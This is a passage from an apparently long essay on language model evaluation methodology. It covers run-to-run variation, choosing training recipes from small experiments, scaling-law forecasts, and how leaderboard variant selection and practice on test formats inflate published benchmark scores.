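| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | Pretraining | 10 at each size | Accuracy mostly consistent; 2 outliers, both at 410 million |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | Pretraining | 5 for each condition | Standard deviation of the loss 0.007 to 0.008 |
| Yu and colleagues | 400 million | Pretraining | 5 for each recipe | Standard deviation 0.4 points, averaged over 22 tests |
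| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | Pretraining | 8 | Swings of 1 to 4 points on most tests, up to 9 on some |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36 billion | Fine-tuning | 3 | Standard deviation 4.4 points |

These rows differ in many ways besides size, so they don't show that variation grows either. The Greek study has the largest model, but it also has the fewest runs, a narrow test and a different kind of training. Its model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos say that nobody knows whether this design adds to the variation.

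Only van der Wal and colleagues varied model size while keeping the rest of the recipe nearly the same, and their evidence goes against a simple decline in variation between runs as models grow. The four smaller sizes produced no outliers in 40 runs, while the largest produced two in ten runs. If loss spikes become more common as models grow, a recipe for a large model could give similar results in most runs and fail badly in a few. The standard deviation from a handful of good runs would then not reflect the risk of failure.

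High scores can also make variation look smaller than it is. When every checkpoint scores between 97 and 99 per cent, the scores can't spread far, and the same was true of the share of Greek in the Greek model's reasoning. The same checkpoints might differ considerably on a harder test.

### What a new seed leaves unchanged

Training again with a new seed repeats only the steps that the seed controls. All five ReScraper runs used the same cleaned text. ReScraper picks its words partly at random, so cleaning the same web pages again would have given slightly different text, and retraining ReScraper would have changed it more. The five runs show how well that one body of text works for training, but not how much the results would vary if the text were produced again.

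Comparing the original BERT with Sellam and colleagues' 25 checkpoints gives some idea of how scores differ when another team follows nearly the same recipe. Sellam and colleagues could not obtain the exact training data, so they used a newer collection made in the same way. They also changed a few settings, including the number of training steps. On most tasks the original's score fell within the range of the 25 checkpoints. But it beat all 25 at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and did worse than the 25 on SQuAD, a reading test.

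If the original were just one more run of the same recipe, it would have a 1 in 13 chance of being the best or worst of the 26 on any given task. Across eight language tasks and two versions of SQuAD, we would expect 0.8 such results on average, but there were three. Because the two SQuAD versions are closely related, this is only moderate evidence that the differences in data and settings moved the scores beyond the range of the seeds. Sellam and colleagues also thought that both chance and the changed set-up could have contributed.

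Rerunning training with a new seed does not repeat the choices that staff make. For each test, Allen-Zhu reported the best result from two learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for standard models, and from three for some of the alternatives. If the learning rates were equally good, the best of two runs would exceed the average by 0.56 standard deviations and the best of three by 0.85. On LAMBADA, the third run would add about 0.4 points. Teams also watch expensive runs and may step in when the loss jumps. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the statistics of the weights in their two bad runs began to look unusual long before the scores fell. But they couldn't reliably predict a run's final accuracy until 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete, too late to save much of the cost.

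Some experiments also remove variation caused by the hardware. Kim and colleagues set up their training so that repeating a run with the same seed would give exactly the same result, even after an interruption. This makes the effect of the seed easier to isolate, but a company that trains on thousands of processors may not have this control.

The evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use, mainly because repeated training is expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford to train larger models. The largest repeated pretraining they list is a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 on 210 billion tokens each and did not release. A developer that spends most of its computing budget on one frontier model cannot afford a second run, so its head of training must estimate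 the model's run-to-run variation from models that are much smaller or were trained differently.

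## Experiments that choose a recipe from small runs

Small models can also help a developer choose a recipe before paying for a large run. The head of training could train one small model with recipe A and another with recipe B, test both on the same benchmark, and use the winner's recipe for next year's model. In Deming's terms, this is an analytic study, because the company wants to predict which recipe will be better at full size. It has no use for the small models afterwards, just as the grower in the wheat trial has no use for the harvested grain.

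Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so small runs take far less compute than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million or 65,536 models with 4 million.

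The large run tests only part of the prediction. If recipe A beats recipe B in the small runs, the company trains its large model with A and learns whether A does as well as expected. It doesn't train a large model with B, so it never learns whether B would have done better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) pointed out this gap in earlier work and filled it by also training larger models with the losing recipes.

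### Twenty-five sets of training text

Magnusson and colleagues made 25 training corpora from public text collections, varying how they mixed, filtered and deduplicated the text. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. All three runs finished at the target size of 1 billion parameters, but the second and third seeds stopped early at the smaller sizes.

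Each model was scored on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair of corpora, the true winner was the one with the higher average score over the three target-size runs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models' scores give the same winner. It was about 80 per cent for models with 150 million parameters, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training one such model takes about 2 per cent as much compute as training a target-size model, so a developer could try all 25 corpora with little more than half the compute of one target-size run.

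The 80 per cent figure gives every pair equal weight, although a wrong choice between two nearly equal corpora does little harm. Some of the "true" winners are also uncertain, because the standard deviation between seeds at the target size was as high as 2 points for some corpora, which gives an average of three runs a standard error of about 1.2 points. Picking the best of 25 corpora is harder than picking the better of two, because the small runs have to rank the best one above all 24 others.

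The success of the predictions also depended on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave consistent predictions from runs that used 100,000 times less computation than the target. BoolQ scores predicted almost nothing until the runs used nearly as much computation as the target.

Comparing recipes at one small size picks the wrong one whenever the recipe that does worse there improves faster and overtakes the other before the target size. Fitting a curve to each recipe's results at several sizes could in principle predict this. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing so, and none led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at one size with the same amount of computation.

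### Which benchmarks support a decision

A benchmark is useful for choosing between recipes if it spreads their scores further apart than chance does. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a number. They take the final scores $m_1,\dots,m_k$ of models trained with different recipes and similar amounts of computation, and the scores of the last few checkpoints from a single run. If $\bar m$ is the average of the final scores, and $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the checkpoint scores, then

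$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max m-\min m}{\bar m},\qquad \text{noise}=\frac{s}{\bar c},$$

and the signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second. Suppose the recipes score between 30 and 40 per cent, with an average of 35, and a run's late checkpoints vary around 35 with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ratio is 20. If the recipes scored between 34 and 36 per cent instead, it would be 4.

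Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise was a good guide by itself. Heineman and colleagues also replaced the usual scores with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. These are some of their results for choosing between recipes at 1 billion parameters from models with 150 million:

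| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Correct decisions | Ratio, bits per byte | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% | 48.0 | 80% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 60% | 29.0 | 62% |

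Small models fail nearly all the GSM8K problems, so counting correct answers hardly separates them. One model may still give the correct answer a higher probability than another, and bits per byte measures this difference. SQuAD shows the limit of the ratio, because it clearly separates models of the same size but their order changes at larger sizes.

Heineman and colleagues' definition also applies the same measure to the small and large models, so the 77 per cent for GSM8K in the right-hand columns is for predicting which large model will have better bits per byte. A company usually wants to know which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested that directly, using small models' probabilities to predict large models' accuracy. The predictions were correct for about 80 per cent of pairs on two programming benchmarks, but little better than guessing on two mathematics benchmarks.

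Measuring noise from late checkpoints avoids the need for repeated training runs. To check this shortcut, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between the late checkpoints of one run. A company with a single run can therefore tell which benchmarks are noisy, but not whether the run itself was lucky, because all of its late checkpoints share the same seed.

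### A warm-up on bracket sequences

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a result from small models would hold for larger ones. Earlier researchers had found that models with at most 1 billion parameters learn faster from ordinary text if they first train briefly on artificial sequences, such as matched brackets. The usual explanation was that the brackets prepare a model for grammar.

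Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with and without a 500-step warm-up on brackets, using four mixtures of text and three model sizes. The table gives the change, in points, in the average score on ten general benchmarks.

| Text mixture | 500 million parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Marin | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
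| OLMo3 | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

On three of the mixtures, results from the smallest models correctly predicted that the warm-up would help the larger ones. But a company that used OLMo3 text would have seen a gain at 500 million parameters, adopted the warm-up and gained nothing at 3 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain the difference. OLMo3 contains more mathematics and less web text than Marin, but neither seems to be the reason. When they cut Marin's share of web text to match OLMo3's and raised its share of mathematics to 17 per cent, far above OLMo3's 3.4 per cent, the gain from the warm-up hardly changed.

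Each figure in the table is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. Using only the final checkpoint would have changed the sign of six of the 12 comparisons on BLiMP, a grammar test, but none of the 12 general comparisons. In one case, the final checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points in grammar and the average showed a loss of 0.3. The two methods tend to agree because the average includes the final checkpoint. When the final checkpoint was compared with the average of the other five, two general comparisons and five grammar comparisons had opposite signs. The general scores were still much steadier, perhaps partly because they combine ten benchmarks.

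Averaging checkpoints doesn't show how much the gain would vary between runs, and most of the comparisons used one run of each recipe. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model on Marin text, where three seeds gave gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

The benefit persisted in larger models trained for longer. After 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter models with the warm-up were ahead by 1.6 points on C4 and 1.2 on Marin. The 7-billion-parameter comparison used only Marin text, and the lead averaged 0.6 points over four stages of training and was 1.0 at the last stage. Each of these longer comparisons used a single pair of runs.

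The results did not support the grammar explanation. Only one of the 12 grammar gains was larger than its variation between checkpoints, but in all 12 cases the warm-up improved the models' recall of a list from earlier in the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues think that matching brackets teaches a model to find things far back in a text. Deming relied on knowledge of the subject to extend a result beyond the test conditions, and someone who believed the grammar explanation would have misjudged where the warm-up would help.

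### Settings that reverse the winner

The winner of a comparison of small runs can also depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original corpus won at a commonly used learning rate, and the version with fewer duplicates won at a slightly higher one.

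A simplified account of a single training step explains how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

$$-\eta g+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h,$$

where $g$ measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction and $h$ measures the harm from stepping too far. Suppose corpus A has $g=1.0$ and $h=4$, while corpus B has $g=0.9$ and $h=2$. A lowers the loss more when $\eta$ is below 0.1, and B does when it is above.

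Data teams usually compare corpora at one fixed learning rate, but the team that trains the large model will tune it to the chosen corpus. The small runs then test recipes that the company will not use. This objection also applies to DataDecide, whose settings depended on model size but not on the corpus. Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate, so that $g$ dominates. Across 23 corpora, this raised the rank correlation between the small models and tuned models with 1 billion parameters to more than 0.95. Their rankings used loss on held-out text, so a benchmark might still rank the corpora differently.

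Lourie and colleagues found that small models are more sensitive to settings than larger ones. They trained models with many randomly chosen settings and counted how many came close to the best loss, which was 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent at 134 million. At those rates, a developer would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size and ten at the larger for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such result. A recipe that loses a comparison between small models after a handful of tries may have lost because of poor settings.

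### Forecasts from scaling curves

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. A common form is

$$L(p,d)=\varepsilon+\frac{a}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{b}{d^{\kappa}},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the number of training tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. If $\iota$ is 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the second term. Researchers train small models of several sizes, choose the five constants that best fit the results, and then put the planned size into the formula.

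FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a forecast by the team that makes the Marin models. The team fitted a scaling law to small models and recorded its prediction before checking it against a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss, and the forecast used 1/300 of the large run's computation. In Kim and colleagues' much smaller models, the standard deviation between seeds was also about 0.2 per cent of the loss. If large runs vary as much, even a formula that predicted the average loss exactly would often miss a single run's loss by this amount.

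Forecasting one recipe's loss is easier than choosing between two recipes whose curves lie close together. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Putting the layers before each block of calculations worked better at every size where the results could be trusted. If each design had its own value of $\varepsilon$, the fitted curves crossed and predicted that the other design would do better at larger sizes, but the curves didn't cross if both designs shared one value. Small models provide little information about $\varepsilon$ because their loss is still far above it, so the long-range forecast depended mostly on whether the value was assumed to be shared. Lourie and colleagues preferred the first design because it was better at sizes near the data and easier to tune.

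They also restrict their method to changes in the model. Models trained on the same text tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal, but this relation does not hold when the text changes. A company choosing between corpora therefore has to forecast benchmark scores as well as loss, and the scores follow less regular trends. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results and found that benchmark performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

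Other forecasts have done better over limited distances:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 points for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those used for the fit. The fit left out models that scored close to guessing.
- Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the results of earlier models to make the forecasts. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.
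- *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts for a model with 12 billion parameters. They were useful only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its computation.

An average error of 2 or 3 points is about as large as the gap between A and B, so separate forecasts for the two recipes could easily come out in the wrong order unless both were wrong in the same direction.

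### A skill that appears in only some runs

A smooth curve can fail badly when only some runs of a recipe learn a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the runs split into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained one model at each size might see a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seed.

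In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two possible rules, only one of which is correct in English. Models with three layers typically scored about 70 per cent on new sentences for which the two rules gave different questions. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. The larger models varied more from run to run, and a forecast based on the three-layer models would have missed both outcomes.

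Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They made 80 copies of a model with 500 million parameters, gave the last part of each copy different random weights, and trained the copies further on news text and exam questions. This procedure only imitates separate training runs, which would have taken far more compute. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned to answer in a valid format, while others did at least as well as guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large learned the format. The loss during training showed no such split, so a developer with an accurate forecast of that loss would not have known from it that the skill might be missing.

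A skill of this kind also makes a small comparison less informative. Suppose 80 per cent of A's runs learn a skill and 60 per cent of B's do. If the company trains one small model with each recipe, there is a 32 per cent chance that only A's model will have the skill and a 12 per cent chance that only B's will. In the remaining 56 per cent of cases, both models or neither will have it, and the test won't distinguish the recipes.

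### What a record of correct predictions supports

A company that has chosen recipes from small runs for years may have a good record, which is evidence for the method. If it checked ten past choices by training the rejected recipes at full size, and all ten choices proved right, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit for the method's success rate would be 74 per cent. That calculation assumes statistical control, and a company that keeps changing its data, architecture and model size has little reason to assume it.

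The published evidence is also limited. DataDecide's 300 pairs all come from the same 25 corpora and one target size, so they are far from 300 independent tests. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not represent future recipes. Their figure of 80 per cent is for the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, which multiplied the computation by about 44. Over longer steps, the average of the ten benchmarks predicted less accurately. On some benchmarks, including MMLU, small models' probabilities still gave more than 80 per cent correct decisions with 10,000 times less computation than the target. A developer who relies on a step that long therefore needs to know which benchmarks still predict well over it.

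The training head can use this record to judge a new way of filtering web text, since many of DataDecide's corpora differed in how they were filtered. No such record exists for a new kind of training data or a new stage of training, so the company could train both the winner and the loser at an intermediate size and on more than one text mixture. In the bracket experiment, a pair of runs at 1 billion parameters on OLMo3 text would have been enough to cast doubt on the warm-up before the company trained anything larger.

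## Observation: inferring training from published scores

Other companies have trained large models with many different recipes, and the scores are public. If every model near the top of a leaderboard (a ranking by test score) used a certain ingredient, the head of training could add it to next year's recipe without paying for an experiment.

Released models can differ in training data, compute, architecture, later training stages and how they were tested. If two of these vary together, the scores can't show which one mattered, a problem statisticians call confounding. When Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora, they trained models of the same sizes on each, so they could attribute a difference in scores to the text.

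*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) groups 56 openly available models by the language of their training text and adjusts for differences in compute. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and about 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English, although both tests are in English. The difference probably came from something else that the developers of the bilingual models also did, but a head of training who saw only these averages might buy Chinese text to raise scores.

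### Publishing the best of many variants

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many variants privately and could choose which one to release. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

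Choosing the best of several scores raises the published figure even when all the variants come from the same recipe. If $N$ scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the highest is

$$\mu+m_N\,\sigma,$$

where $m_N$ is 1.54 for ten variants and 2.00 for 27. Suppose recipe B produces checkpoints that average 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who trains ten of them and publishes the best score should expect to publish $76+1.54\times2$, or 79.1 per cent. That is model A's score, obtained with B's recipe.

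Some of that gain may be real. Suppose half the variance comes from lasting differences between the checkpoints and half from luck in the test, such as which visitors happened to vote. The winner's true score is then about 77.5 on average, so a retest would give about that score instead of the published 79.1. A new run of the recipe would average 76.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect on Arena scores but gave two different figures, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

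Chance variation in the votes alone would produce about the same estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The estimate is therefore little evidence about real differences between variants, and their size in the simulation was an assumption. Outsiders can't measure these differences because the developers haven't published their private scores.

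In a small test of their own, Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint of a Cohere model twice without telling the operators. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, and the 17-point gap is well within the combined margin of about 30. But a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores still gains from the noise. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap slightly exceeds the combined margin of about 34 points, so it is weak evidence that the variants really differed.

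LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new visitors vote, and that any lasting gain must come from a better model. This should satisfy the help-desk manager, who wants the best checkpoint and doesn't mind how many others the developer discarded. It doesn't help the training head, because fresh votes correct the chosen checkpoint's score but don't make that checkpoint more typical of its recipe. The programmer Simon Willison complained that hiding the other scores also hides useful evidence of how well a company builds models. Meta's 27 scores would have shown how much its variants differed, although some may have shared most of their training.

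If a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena has said it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want every variant's score published permanently. The training head would learn how far the winner scored above the other variants only under their proposal.

### Practising for the test

A developer can also raise a score by preparing a model for the kind of task in a test, without using the test's own items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models added worked instructions to the pretraining text, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like questions and answers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes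 a more direct method, in which a classifier ranks web documents by their resemblance to benchmark examples and the developer keeps the top 10 per cent of the text. Even choosing a corpus by testing small models on a benchmark prepares a model for that benchmark to some extent.

To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided their 56 models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They modelled a model's accuracy $A$ as

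$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon.$$

Here $C$ is the pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the level at which scores start to rise above guessing, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $\epsilon$ is random error. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at the same compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. The apparent benefit of Chinese text shrank to about 1 point on each test. Developers who used Chinese text had probably also trained their models more on questions like those in the tests.

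Leaked test items could have produced similar leads, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions but changed their format. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, the prompt omits the options, and the evaluator takes the possible answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
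|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models had a clear lead only when they had to choose a letter. If they had memorised the answers to leaked questions, they should have led in the cloze format too. It seems they were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't know much more than the older models.

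Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap on purpose. Fine-tuning older models on the practice questions gave them a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the same models without practice. After both groups received further practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of generations because the researchers decided which models got the practice.

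Models trained with more compute still did better after this much practice, and compute still explained about 99 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores, so practice didn't make all models look alike. But the evidence for GSM8K is less precise than a half-point gap suggests. In a more flexible analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that the part of the newer models' lead that practice doesn't explain was close to zero on both tests, with a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. The newer recipes could therefore still be about 6 points better or worse at arithmetic problems.

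The adjustment also needs suitable practice material. On MMLU Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the same multiple-choice practice cut the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Most of the practice questions had four options. When the researchers removed six wrong answers from every MMLU Pro question, practice cut the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

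Practice is part of a recipe, so the newer recipes did produce higher scores, but the adjustment changes the lesson for the training head. If most of a rival's 19-point lead comes from practice, the company may be able to match it with a short round of fine-tuning and leave the rest of its recipe alone. The practice may also be of little use on the help desk, where customers' questions don't come with four options. Singh and colleagues saw a similarly narrow gain when they fine-tuned a model on data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by a language model, so the result may not apply to live votes.

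Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to models that work through mathematics problems step by step. They found that fine-tuning for practice can be unreliable for these models, because one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the practice set. Their alternative gives the model one question with a known answer, then trains it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer it gives most often.

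In published results, models fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the original. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models, including the original, this practice, the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's worked answers, kept its lead. Many of the fine-tuned models had already been through reinforcement learning, and this practice is also reinforcement learning, so the original may have caught up partly because it received a version of the same training that uses less compute. A head of training would still want to know that this version does nearly as well.

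### Three histories of one score

Suppose a rival publishes a score of 79 per cent on a multiple-choice test. The recipe may simply produce checkpoints that score 79. It may average 76, with the rival publishing the best of ten runs. Or practice with the format may have added 6 points to what would otherwise be 73. If luck in training carries over to other formats, the three histories lead to different results later:

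| History of the 79 per cent score | Same checkpoint, new format | New run, same format | New run, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe averages 79 in any format | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Best of ten runs that average 76 | 79 | 76 | 76 |
| 6 points come from practice with the format | 73 | 79 | 73 |

An outsider can check the first column of results by testing the released model in another format. Checking the other two columns requires a new training run, which usually only the rival could do.

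Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether a model's history can be inferred from its scores. They trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only each model's compute and its score. It was right 65 per cent of the time with MMLU scores and 74 per cent with GSM8K scores, where guessing would give 50. After they fine-tuned the older models for practice, its accuracy fell to 52 or 53 per cent, so compute and score could barely distinguish a newer model from an older one with added practice.

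Very different training plans can also produce similar scores. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion. Training them took similar amounts of compute, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they performed about equally well.

### Patterns across many models

One score reveals little about how a model was trained, but the scores of many models follow regular patterns. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. They used existing models instead of training new ones for the purpose, as an ordinary scaling law requires.

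They looked for a few weighted averages of the benchmark scores that capture most of the differences between models. One such average accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 per cent. Let $S_m$ be the list of these three numbers for model $m$, which belongs to family $f$ and used compute $C_m$. Ruan and colleagues assumed that

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f$$

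and that the model's error rate $E_m$ on some other task follows

$$\log\frac{E_m}{1-E_m}\approx\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha.$$

The first formula relates a model family's compute to its ability, using values of $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ specific to that family. The second has no $f$, so it applies to every family. A researcher can fit it to weak models from many developers and use it to predict how stronger models will perform.

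Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones, including on tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. These predictions were much better than those based on compute alone. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newly released models, and the predictions were again accurate. This is a demanding test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't yet exist.

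These predictions use a checkpoint's scores on some tests to estimate its score on another. The help-desk manager could use the method to narrow down a list of models. The training head can't use it to separate the effects of data, architecture and everything else the developer did, because $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ combine them. A family with a high $\theta_f$ gains a lot from extra compute, but nobody can tell why from the formula. A new recipe also has no values for $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ until somebody has trained several models with it.

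Ruan and colleagues' work on prompting methods comes closer to a controlled experiment. The researchers themselves applied chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning, and tested the same models with and without it, so each model served as its own control. They used the weaker models to predict correctly how much the stronger ones would gain.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, a score that only a small share of models exceed. They fitted these limits to earlier models and checked how many later ones stayed below them. If a limit is meant to hold for 95 per cent of models and 94 per cent of later ones stay below it, the error is 1 percentage point. The error was under 2 percentage points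 on four of the six tests, but in mathematical reasoning later models kept exceeding the old limits.

Deming accepted predictions of this kind when a process was in statistical control. For four of the tests, the upper limits behaved much as they would if the industry's output were stable in this respect, but in mathematics the output clearly wasn't stable. A head of training could use a stable limit to judge whether a target for next year's model is realistic, but not to work out which training recipe would reach it.

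### When rankings are more reliable than scores

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the work on the test task, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, because rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. Rankings also carried over much better than scores on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test.

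Hardt's best evidence for a claim about training is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers matched to ImageNet in size but otherwise made as different as possible. They trained the main architectures of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because the researchers trained new checkpoints, whereas Recht and colleagues tested existing ones on a new test set, the result supports a conclusion about the architectures themselves.

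Hardt thinks that language models have weakened this argument. In the ImageNet period, competitors trained their models on the same images, but language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it more for the test. Many leaderboards also combine several tests into one ranking, in which adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

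Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether equal practice restores the agreement between benchmarks. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the average share of pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76 to 88 per cent.

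After practice, a single factor also explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, concludes that separate skills improve in different ways across benchmarks and model families. Both findings could be right if uneven practice produces some of the separate skills seen in released models, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt suggest.

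An 88 per cent agreement is less useful than it sounds for choosing between close rivals. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will put the largest above the smallest. The disagreements are probably mostly between models of similar quality, and two recipes that a training head is seriously considering will usually be similar in quality too.

### Assumptions behind each inference

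Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose readings need added assumptions before they support a conclusion. They write this as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I,$$

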